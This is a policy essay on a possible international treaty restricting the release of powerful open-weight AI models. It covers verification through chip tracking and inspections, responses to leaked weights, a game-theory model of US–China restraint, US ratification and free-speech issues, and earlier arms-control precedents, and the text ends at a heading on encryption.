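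Testing how much a released model would help someone make a biological weapon requires an experiment with people. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills, and let half of them use a new open-weight model with its refusals removed while the rest use the internet and older models. If 5% of novices succeeded without the new model and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. A small trial could therefore easily miss a doubling of the success rate.

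## Whether breaches could be detected and remedied

A developer that publishes a model to win users has to tell people where to find it, so foreign governments learn of the release at about the same time as everyone else. They can then download the weights and test them without trusting the developer, as Loke and Casper point out in The Wire China. Secret training runs are much harder for inspectors to detect.

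Inspectors who find an unlawful training run can stop it before it produces a finished model, but by the time they find an unlawful release, other people may already have the weights. To enforce a treaty on releases, inspectors would therefore need some warning before the upload, and most ways of getting it are the same ones they would use to enforce a treaty on training.

Some releases would also be hard to detect. Somebody could sell a restricted model to a criminal group or share it in a private forum, and governments might learn of it only after an attack.

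### What investigators would have to establish

| Question | Possible evidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody publish a model? | Platforms, file-sharing networks and forums | Easy for a public upload, hard for private sharing |
| Does it cross the threshold? | Parameter count, tests, training records | Easy for parameters, harder for abilities, very hard for training compute without the developer's help |
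| Who published it? | Comparison with known models, account details, server logs | Easy if the developer announces it, hard if the uploader is anonymous |
| Was it deliberate, a leak or a theft? | Server logs, interviews, intelligence | Hard, because the accused developer or state holds most of the evidence |
| Does anyone hold restricted models in secret? | Chip records, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence | Moderate for large training projects, extremely hard for a copied file |

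Publishing a model's weights removes one difficulty in testing closed models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that testers have to make sure they are evaluating the correct model, since a government could hand over a weaker one. Testers who approve a model for release can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file does, and anyone can later check whether the published file has the same hash.

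Governments could still disagree about whether the treaty restricted a published model. Tests of a model's abilities remain unreliable, and a government protecting its own company could cite whichever test gave the lowest score. The treaty would have to name in advance the tests and the scores at which a model becomes restricted.

A developer that gives a model to 200 institutions can make leaks easier to trace by marking each copy with different tiny changes to the weights. Eight yes-or-no differences are enough to label 256 copies, and repeating them throughout the file makes them harder to erase. Two institutions could still find and remove the marks by comparing their copies.

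In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Within days the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that the model was a compressed, watermarked copy of one of the company's older models, and that a customer's employee had leaked it. Attribution was quick because Mistral recognised the model and chose to confirm its origin. A government that had arranged the release would not identify the model in this way.

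### Checks before a release

Most proposals for checking earlier stages rely on tracking AI chips, which inspectors can count. Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide make the main processing part of these chips. The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would give each state 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, with its location and, where possible, serial numbers. Each state would then have to update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

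A chip register needs no new technology, but it would be incomplete at first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

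Location checks would show whether registered chips stay where their owners say they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can only delay the answer, so a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, cannot pass for one in Singapore.

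Scher and Thiergart warn that this fails if someone extracts the key, because a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. It also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. But much of the groundwork exists. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia already offers chips that have an identity fused into the hardware and can sign a record of the low-level software they are running.

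In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking rules in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, told Congressman Bill Foster in technical discussions that tracking is feasible. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) expect that such checks could start within about a year.

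Inspectors can visit data centres now if governments let them in, and they need to check only a sample of the chips. If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But inspections can go wrong. In a 2026 American indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled equipment to China and replaced it with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that machines work and look for tampered stickers.

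Inspectors could use training records to check what the chips had been doing. A data centre running 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the chips' rated speed. If inspectors can account for 97% of the chip-hours, the rest could have supplied only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴. But the unaccounted-for compute from four such months would exceed the limit, so inspectors would have to keep a running total.

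Inspectors could check the records by repeating a randomly chosen part of the declared work and comparing the results. This would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They say most of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

Inspectors could also monitor the work directly through the chips or devices attached to them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe security features inside the chip, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect states could get round all of these until researchers make substantial progress. The inspected state owns the chips and may have months to tamper with them. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first.

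Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence need much less preparation, though Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Whistleblowers are much more likely to reveal secret training than a planned release, because more people are likely to know about the training. If each of 200 people on a secret training project has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 87%. If only five people know about a plan to upload a finished model, the chance is 5%. Intelligence agencies may learn of such a plan by intercepting messages, but may be unwilling to show other governments the proof.

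### What inspectors would still miss

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. The smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. If a state actively hides its facilities, they think even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected.

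At 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A container of 100 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. A treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be much easier to verify than one with the MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴, but it would leave a larger number of dangerous models unrestricted as training methods improve.

Chip checks are even less useful for finding a finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 5.6 terabytes of weights fit on one large hard drive, which satellites cannot detect. The draft on If Anyone Builds It would let inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours of calling for an inspection. The site's operator could not empty a large data centre unnoticed in that time, but could send the weights elsewhere or wipe the disk.

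The best place to prevent a leak or theft is the data centre that holds the weights, and Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security there. One simple measure would be to limit how fast data can leave. At 100 megabits per second, K3.1 Pro's full weights would take five days to copy out, and a four-bit version about 31 hours, which would give guards time to notice. The same connection could still, in principle, carry about three million tokens of plain text a second to customers. The limit would slow down a foreign hacker, but it wouldn't stop an employee with a hard drive or a government that wanted the model released.

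### What governments could do after a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at the detection of a violation and leaves open what response would deter one. When model weights are released, the quickest response is to make platforms delete the files. Speed helps most with very large models such as K3.1 Pro, which take longer to download, so a platform that acted within an hour might prevent most complete copies. A 60-gigabyte model, by contrast, takes only eight minutes to download on a one-gigabit connection.

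After a takedown, people can upload the weights again. Platforms could block files with the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so to catch altered copies they would have to compare the weights themselves. File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no central operator who could be ordered to remove a file. In March 2023, about a week after Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, someone shared the weights on BitTorrent, and Meta was never able to withdraw them from circulation. In the United States, a takedown order might also face a free-speech challenge.

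Platforms could do more by holding large uploads from unknown accounts for a day and comparing them with a list of restricted models before making them public. This would delay some harmless releases and work only on platforms that governments can regulate. Neither checking uploads nor deleting them would affect copies already on people's own machines.

A treaty could make some of those private copies less useful by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent many chips and refuse to run restricted models for them. Even the four-bit version of K3.1 Pro needs slightly more memory than the MIRI team's rules would allow outside a monitored facility. Stronger compression would bring it below the limit but would probably reduce its quality, and the rule would not cover smaller models. Cloud companies may also find it hard to recognise a restricted model if the customer encrypts it.

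Penalties on developers work best as a deterrent, because a fine after a release does not remove any copies. A company that expects to gain $200 million from publishing a restricted model would be deterred by a $250 million fine if it were certain to be caught. If it could upload the model anonymously with only a 10% chance of being identified, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, which many start-ups could not pay. But a company that hides its name also gives up most of the customers it hoped to win, so penalties should deter most commercial releases. They will do less to deter an angry employee, an activist or an intelligence agency.

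If a government protects the developer or published the model itself, other states can use trade measures. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It lists economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the appeal would probably fail against either. No member can veto decisions of the draft's own executive council, so a majority of its 15 members could find a state in violation and call for sanctions, but each government would still have to impose them itself.

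Cutting off AI chip sales is an obvious sanction, but a government can use it only while it still allows those sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 American lawmakers cleared the way for a bill barring sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If the bill passes, the United States could offer to resume sales as a reward for compliance, but could no longer threaten to stop them after a breach. Trade sanctions might discourage the next release, but they would not remove copies of weights already released.

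As a last resort, the draft would allow cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, but only to stop the development or deployment of superintelligence. It does not clearly authorise these measures against somebody who publishes a less powerful model. They would also achieve little after a release, because bombing a data centre can stop a training run but cannot delete files in other countries. Under the draft, an attack must end once the dangerous activity has stopped or the state has surrendered its hardware, but no single state can end the danger by surrendering its hardware once a model is public.

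Since none of these measures recovers private copies, a treaty should also set out how governments would limit the damage. Testing institutes could examine the model immediately, and companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. These steps would help much more against hacking than against biological weapons.

### An anonymous upload

Suppose a new account uploads a restricted model to Hugging Face and posts a BitTorrent link. The 1.4-terabyte file takes about 19 minutes to download on a ten-gigabit-per-second line. Hugging Face removes it after three hours, but by then dozens of people have complete copies and some are sharing them. The upload came from an internet address in a treaty member country, whose government denies involvement.

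Testers can count a released model's parameters within a day and finish the agreed tests within a week or two. To find out whose model it is, they compare its weights with those of known models. The comparison may show that it was built from an earlier open-weight model, but not who trained it further. If a company in the accused country sells access to a similar model, and its service reveals the probability the model gives to each possible next word, testers can send both models the same questions and compare these probabilities. A close match on thousands of questions would be strong evidence that the released model is the company's.

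A treaty could make this step much quicker by requiring developers to deposit a fingerprint of each restricted model with the testing body. The fingerprint could be a small sample of the weights, large enough to identify a modified copy but too small to run the model. The testing body would not have fingerprints of models that a state had trained in secret.

The company now says hackers stole the model. The internet address the file was sent from proves little, because a foreign hacker could have sent it through a computer in that country. The best evidence is probably in the company's server logs, which the government refuses to let inspectors see.

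A government's refusal to allow inspection is weak evidence that it deliberately released model weights, because an innocent government might also refuse in order to protect other secrets. Suppose investigators initially put the chance of a deliberate release at 25%, and think a guilty government would refuse 90% of the time and an innocent one 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to 33%. Few governments would impose heavy sanctions on that basis, let alone bomb a data centre.

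The treaty could remove the need to prove intent. Baker and colleagues note that states could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The treaty could also make each state responsible for any restricted model that gets out of its territory, whether through theft, carelessness or policy. An accused government would then face a penalty even if its denial were true, so governments would have a strong reason to make their companies protect model weights.

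But strict responsibility could tempt a rival to steal a model and publish it to get the victim blamed. It might also lead a company to conceal a theft, even though prompt reporting would give others time to prepare. A sensible rule would set a modest fixed penalty for failing to protect a model, reduce it for states that report quickly and admit inspectors, and reserve severe sanctions for cases with good evidence of deliberate release. A country that had never joined the treaty would owe none of these duties, and other governments could use only the sanctions available against any outsider.

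Whatever the investigators conclude, the model stays in circulation.

### Deterring releases and slowing their spread

Supporters of a treaty can reply that few laws prevent every violation. On chip controls, Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worthwhile even if people can evade it, provided it makes evasion more costly. A release treaty might persuade most companies to withhold dangerous models. It might also keep leaked models off popular platforms and make the largest ones hard to run.

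This reply is convincing for companies that publish under their own names, since others would notice a breach at once and the companies have customers to lose. As with national bans, it is much weaker for a model that could help a single group start a pandemic, where security before release matters far more than punishment afterwards.

Governments could test part of the claim without waiting for a treaty. Platforms could agree to let researchers upload a harmless new model, order its removal an hour later, and count how many working copies remained available after a day, a week and a month. People would have to want the model, or the test would overstate how well takedown works. If most searches still led to a working copy after a week, takedown would be doing little to slow the spread. Investigators who had not been told who uploaded the model could also try to identify the uploader, which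 would give a rough success rate for attribution.

Evidence on deterrence would have to come from a country that started refusing permission for some releases. Researchers could count how many developers withheld models that failed the tests, how many moved abroad, and how many refused models appeared online anyway. They would also need to compare the capability lag before and after the rule took effect, and ideally compare it with the lag in countries without such a rule. If the lag grew from six months to a year and leaks stayed rare, the rule would probably have created a useful delay. If refused models usually appeared online within weeks, stronger penalties might help where investigators could identify the uploader. Otherwise, governments would do better to focus on securing the weights and preparing defences.

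## Whether the United States, China and other states would agree

Nobody can recover weights once they are public, so a treaty on release would work mainly if governments wanted to comply with it. Their willingness would depend on how dangerous they think a release is, and on what they would gain or lose compared with their rivals.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states each have a developer with a dangerous model. Each government decides whether to let its developer release the weights, without knowing what the other will do. If either model is released, both states suffer a harm *h*. If only one state allows release, it gains a benefit *b*, such as foreign users and influence, and the other loses a further *c* because its companies lose business. If both allow release, the gains cancel out and each gets −*h*. If both withhold, each gets 0.

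The table gives one state's payoffs for the invented values *b* = 3 and *c* = 2.

| This state | Other state | Payoff | If *h* = 5 | If *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds | Withholds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Releases | Withholds | *b* − *h* | −2 | 2 |
| Withholds | Releases | −*h* − *c* | −7 | −3 |
| Releases | Releases | −*h* | −5 | −1 |

When *h* is 5, a government that expects the other to withhold should withhold too, since 0 is better than −2. If it expects the other to release, it should also release, since −5 is better than −7. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual release. Both governments prefer restraint, and their problem is assurance. If *q* is the probability that the other withholds, withholding is the better choice when

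*q* > *c* / (*c* + *h* − *b*),

which is 50% here.

When *h* is 1, each government does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and get −1, although both would get 0 if they withheld. Being certain that the other will withhold doesn't change a government's choice, because it would still prefer 2 to 0. A penalty of more than 2 on any release, or a payment of more than 2 for withholding, would change it.

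Mutual restraint is stable whenever *h* is greater than *b*, but mutual release is also stable, however large *h* is. A government whose rival has already published suffers the harm anyway, and holding back would add a further loss of *c*. A larger *h* still makes restraint easier to reach, because each government needs less confidence that the other will withhold. If *h* were 10, a 22% chance would be enough.

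Governments act on their own estimates of the harm, *h*, which may differ. If one government thinks it is 5 and the other thinks it is 1, the second will release regardless, and the first, expecting this, will release too. Sharing test results would help if it raised the second government's estimate above 3. But restraint would stop being stable if the results convinced the first government that the harm was below 3.

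Among other simplifications, the game treats the two states as identical, but China and the United States have very different reasons to publish model weights.

### What China gets from open weights

China is short of chips. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind. The figures Gomes cites for large AI clusters imply a ratio closer to a fifth, but the shortage is large by either estimate. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* adds that Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American factories can.

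Publishing weights partly makes up for Chinese start-ups' shortage of chips. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that these companies struggle to serve their users and train the next model on the same limited supply. When they publish a model, other people run it on their own computers, and developers around the world improve it. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to it. According to Sharma, eight of them had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out this spring.

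Worldwide adoption also brings influence. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Cheung and Wang say its main benefit is access to models. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor they quote, expects countries that adopt the models to "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. Companies have their own reasons for publishing weights. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that American customers "just don't accept your API", meaning its hosted service, so the company had to publish weights to enter that market.

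All this suggests that *b* is large for China, but it may shrink. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen 3 Max. Webster thinks Alibaba has withheld some models for business reasons, since it is a big cloud provider and can earn money by serving them. If Z.ai and Moonshot get enough chips to serve their own models this way, they may lose interest in publishing their best ones, and a treaty would then hurt them less.

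The Chinese government also wants models that foreigners cannot switch off. Cheung and Wang explain that officials, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data only if they hold the weights. A treaty could meet this need and still ban public release by letting Chinese developers give their government private copies. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank quoted in Asia Times (2026), says China's greatest advantage is its many factories and other uses for AI, not building the largest model. Under such a treaty, those factories could also keep using unpublished Chinese models.

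Webster doubts that open models will eventually frighten the Communist Party by helping dissidents, as outsiders often guess. The authorities already monitor the platforms people use to communicate, developers train political limits into the models, and the hardware to run the best ones can cost millions of dollars. Officials also have not seen enough danger abroad to block releases. They could have stopped DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and did not. A Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing such models changes little, because few people have the computers to misuse them on a large scale and the United States already has better models. The ARTEX attacks have since weakened that argument, because the attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's cheap Flash models.

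Webster thinks Beijing might raise its estimate of *h* after a cyber disaster that people blame on a Chinese model, with recriminations like those over Covid-19, or after a demonstration that a model can help make a new pathogen. Even then, officials might require filtering or other safeguards instead of stopping releases. They may also expect American companies, which are about six months ahead, to run into any new danger first, giving China time to react. If officials think this way, they have little reason to sign a treaty early.

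Still, some Chinese scholars want limits. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to register basic open technology. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that bears on national security would normally stay unpublished. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any that could help synthesise biological or chemical weapons. Cheung and Wang found this approach gaining support in August. But the rules proposed in October include little from the stricter tiers, and the commerce ministry promised at the time to simplify licensing for open-source exports, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

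CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) predicts that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier. If that is right, China may eventually restrict its most dangerous models for its own reasons, and a treaty limited to those models would then require little beyond what China was already doing.

China would probably want something in return for a broader agreement. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, says the issues China truly cares about are access to technology and looser export controls, and predicts that Washington will not compromise on them. Chen also suspects the United States of promoting global rules that would hold other countries back permanently. This is one commentator's opinion, but China's official position on sanctions is consistent with it. The commerce ministry said in October that it firmly opposed them,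 according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### What the United States would give up

The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, so they would lose few sales under a ban on publishing dangerous models. Companies that sell hosted access might even gain customers. For the United States, *b* may therefore be close to zero. If it were zero, an American government that estimated *h* at only 1 would still withhold if China did too.

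American officials worry more about *c*, the loss to the United States when it withholds model weights and China publishes its own. Hedlin warns that the United States will cede the worldwide open-model ecosystem to China unless it develops safer open models. Sharma compares the danger with telecom equipment. American networks installed cheap Chinese hardware, and Congress later had to find nearly $5 billion to replace it, which still isn't finished. Users of a Chinese model would similarly depend on its supplier for the next release. Sharma admits that this dependence is weak today, since a ministry can move to an American model within months. So *c* is probably modest now but could grow.

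Washington's stated policy is against a release treaty, though on these interests alone it might welcome one that stopped Chinese releases. The executive order of June 2026 rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing new models (quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, 2026). A release treaty would need such a requirement. In August the government planned to exempt open models even from its voluntary review (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). A president can replace an order at any time, but businesses would object. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

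The administration also opposes international limits in principle. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at a summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while it opposes formal structures.

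Competition with China could help or hinder a treaty. President Trump has said of AI that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", so he is unlikely to accept a limit on training. A limit on release, however, would let American companies keep building stronger models and selling access to them, so Chinese officials might see it as a plan to protect the American lead. The US government's recent measures do little to ease that suspicion. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) points out that it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products shortly before a November conference in Wuzhen, although Microsoft already offered one of DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers.

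### Europe, the Gulf states, India and poorer countries

Most other states do not yet have a developer capable of building advanced models and could join a treaty later, but until then any of them could host model weights that the treaty bans. Several also distrust both the United States and China.

The European Union already has binding rules for powerful models, so testing before release would be less of a change there than in the United States. It also has Mistral, which publishes weights, and it wants to depend less on American technology. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the EU stressed digital sovereignty after the June directive cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. European governments would probably ask for a say in which models a treaty restricts and a promise that Washington would not cut them off again.

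The United Arab Emirates has money for data centres and has published its own open-weight models, the Falcon series. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the country's aim was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". The country depends on American chips, which gives Washington some influence over whether it joins a treaty. The Emirates and their neighbours would presumably want a dependable supply of chips in return for joining.

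India would probably object to a treaty that let two countries keep powerful models while forbidding everyone else to publish any. It has long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason, since it considers the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unfair. At the AI summit it hosted in February, India presented itself as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Representatives of more than 100 countries attended, and the discussions had moved from hypothetical dangers to spreading AI's benefits.

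Poorer countries have the most to lose from restrictions on open weights, though they also have the least bargaining power. CNAS (2026) finds that governments increasingly see open weights as the most practical way to avoid depending on a single supplier. According to Sharma, Malaysian officials describe Chinese models as "something you can control". South-East Asian developers build on both American and Chinese models so that neither country can use their dependence as leverage.

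Both powers court these governments and put pressure on them. By the time of the Axios report, 35 countries had signed an American-led Declaration on AI Opportunity, while China has its new organisation in Shanghai. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day, after the United States objected. Such pressure might get governments to sign a treaty, but a government that signed reluctantly would have little interest in searching its own data centres for forbidden models.

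Sharma thinks an American offer that could compete with China's would combine good open models with affordable computing and financing. A treaty would rule out the most powerful open models, so the United States would have to offer more generous computing and financing, along with hosted access to those models in place of their weights. Promises of access are hard to trust at the moment because Washington barred even its allies from Mythos and Fable 5 before it relented, as CEPA's *AI Confusion* recounts.

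The promise would be more credible if copies of restricted models were kept in a few regional data centres with international staff, where no single government could turn them off. But each copy adds a risk of theft. If each of ten centres had an independent 0.5% chance per year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5% a year. With 200 institutions at the same risk, it would be about 63%. For a model that could start a pandemic, even 5% is probably too high.

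### Ratification and free speech

Under the US Constitution, two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, which means 67 votes if all 100 attend. A treaty on model weights would almost certainly need votes from both parties. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which got only 48 votes. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification, and it is very unlikely to reject a treaty the Party leadership has negotiated.

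In the game, with *h* at 5, China should withhold only if it thinks the United States is more than 50% likely to withhold too. If Chinese officials put the chance of Senate approval at 40% and expected American companies to publish weights without it, China would have no reason to withhold first. The two governments could address this by having their obligations take effect on the same day.

A president can also make binding agreements without two thirds of the Senate, with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress or, in some cases, alone. An agreement made by the president alone would still need the authority of a law to stop an American company from publishing model weights. According to Reason, the June directive probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A president might try to use the same law to enforce such an agreement, but American export rules have long excluded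 published information. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies to government purchasing, and that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful.

Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the First Amendment's protection of speech. If weights count as fully protected speech, a ban based on what they convey would have to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would be enough.

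Nobody knows whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they mostly do not, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Another Lawfare essay replies that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech". *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes the middle position that a law on weights could be unconstitutional, but safety laws need not be.

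The argument was still going on in November 2026. Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026) presents a paper arguing that language models lack the intention and consciousness behind human speech. This claim mainly concerns the text a model produces. A court could accept it and still treat the publication of weights as speech by the developer's human staff.

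The procedure for approving releases could create its own legal problem in the United States. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, yet they classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they publish. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there.

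If courts applied the same standard to weights, a treaty could not treat a lack of response from the testers as a refusal, although that is the safest rule because released weights cannot be recalled. An American agency would also have to defend each refusal before a judge, perhaps with classified evidence about weapons. Vagle advised in October 2026 that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections without waiting for the courts to decide. Those protections would make the American law more likely to survive a court challenge, but they would also slow approvals and make refusals harder to sustain.

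The Senate could attach a reservation, a statement that the United States does not accept part of a treaty. It attached one in 1992 to a human rights covenant that requires states to prohibit war propaganda, because the requirement might conflict with free speech. A similar reservation here could exempt the publications the treaty was meant to stop. Without one, a court might strike down the American law that carries out the treaty years after ratification. The United States would then be violating the treaty with no way to comply, while China still restrained its own companies.

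### What the states might trade

The simplest bargain is a pact among the few states with capable developers. It is easier to reach than a global treaty because each member has to trust fewer governments. With *h* at 5 and one partner, a government needs to be more than 50% confident that the partner will withhold. With three partners acting independently, any of which could cause the same harm, it needs about 79% confidence in each, and with five, about 87%. The United States and China could therefore start together, bring in France early, and use their markets and chip supplies to press states that later produced a dangerous model.

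Such a pact would be lopsided, because China publishes most of the strongest open-weight models and would give up more. Suppose the United States gains nothing from releasing alone and believes *h* is 5, while China gains 3 and believes *h* is 1. Without a deal, China releases and the United States follows and ends up with −5. If the United States paid China to withhold, any payment above 2 would leave China better off than releasing alone, and any payment below 5 would leave the United States better off than it would be without a deal. The two governments could therefore reach a bargain despite disagreeing about the danger, provided the more worried one is willing to pay.

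It is much harder to find something the United States could offer China in return. China wants chips, but chips would help it train the stronger models that American officials fear most, and most American advocates of talks refuse to trade them. Washington could more easily drop its threats of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, let them sell hosted services in the United States, or offer to use the best closed American models to find flaws in software that Chinese hospitals and banks rely on. None of these would satisfy Chen Xia. They might be enough for a narrow agreement, but probably not for one that stopped the release of China's best models.

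The two sides would also have to trust each other to keep the bargain. If the United States delivered a large shipment of chips at once, China could take them and publish the weights anyway. If it offered hosted access instead, it could cut China off at any time. Small, regular installments would suit both better, because each side could stop after a breach before it had lost much. But one forbidden release could still do more harm than the United States would save by ending the installments.

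A narrow rule on biological risk has the best chance of being agreed. The United States and China would both suffer in a pandemic, and very few of a model's customers need help with dangerous viruses. If filtering works as well on large models as it did on small ones, developers could also comply without keeping the whole model closed. A state that broke the rule would gain little beyond avoiding the work of filtering and testing. If that made both *b* and *c* equal to 0.5, mutual restraint would be stable even for a government that put *h* at 1.

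The rule would also fit what each side already says. Huang Li's proposed list would bar the release of models that could help synthesise biological weapons, and Amodei thinks limited cooperation on AI-made biological weapons may be possible. In an American court, preventing a pandemic is about as compelling a reason as a government can have, and a ban on models with a few specific abilities is easier to defend than a ban on all large models. But the governments would have to agree on tests, and both would hesitate to reveal what they know about weapons. Without tests, the promise would resemble their understanding on human control of military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how to carry out that understanding.

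A rule covering only biological risks would not address hacking, for which the evidence of actual harm is much stronger. An agreement on hacking would be harder to reach, because the American and Chinese governments both use hacking tools and many defenders need the same models as attackers. The biological rule could begin as matching national laws with a shared test, which would fit Washington's preference for voluntary cooperation. A binding version would still need approval from Congress, and probably the votes of 67 senators if it were a treaty, but legislators would find it easier to support than a general limit on open models.

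## What earlier agreements on dangerous or easily copied technology achieved

People on both sides of the debate about model weights cite the results of earlier government efforts to keep dangerous technology from spreading. How useful each case is as a guide depends on what it restricted, how easily people could copy the restricted technology, how governments checked compliance, and what happened when countries stayed out or cheated.

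| Restriction | What it covered | Could people copy it? | Checks | Holdouts and breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US encryption controls, until 2000 | Exports of strong encryption | Yes, for almost nothing | Licences and criminal investigations | Foreign programmers wrote their own |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons | Designs yes, uranium and plutonium no | Inspections of nuclear material | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left |
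| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Making and keeping germ weapons | Yes, microbes multiply | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | Making and trading ozone-depleting chemicals | Formulas yes, tonnes of gas no | National reports and air measurements | Every UN member joined, but illegal production resumed in China |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Making, keeping and using chemical weapons | Recipes yes, large stocks no | Declarations and inspections | Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside, and Syria cheated after joining |

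### Encryption

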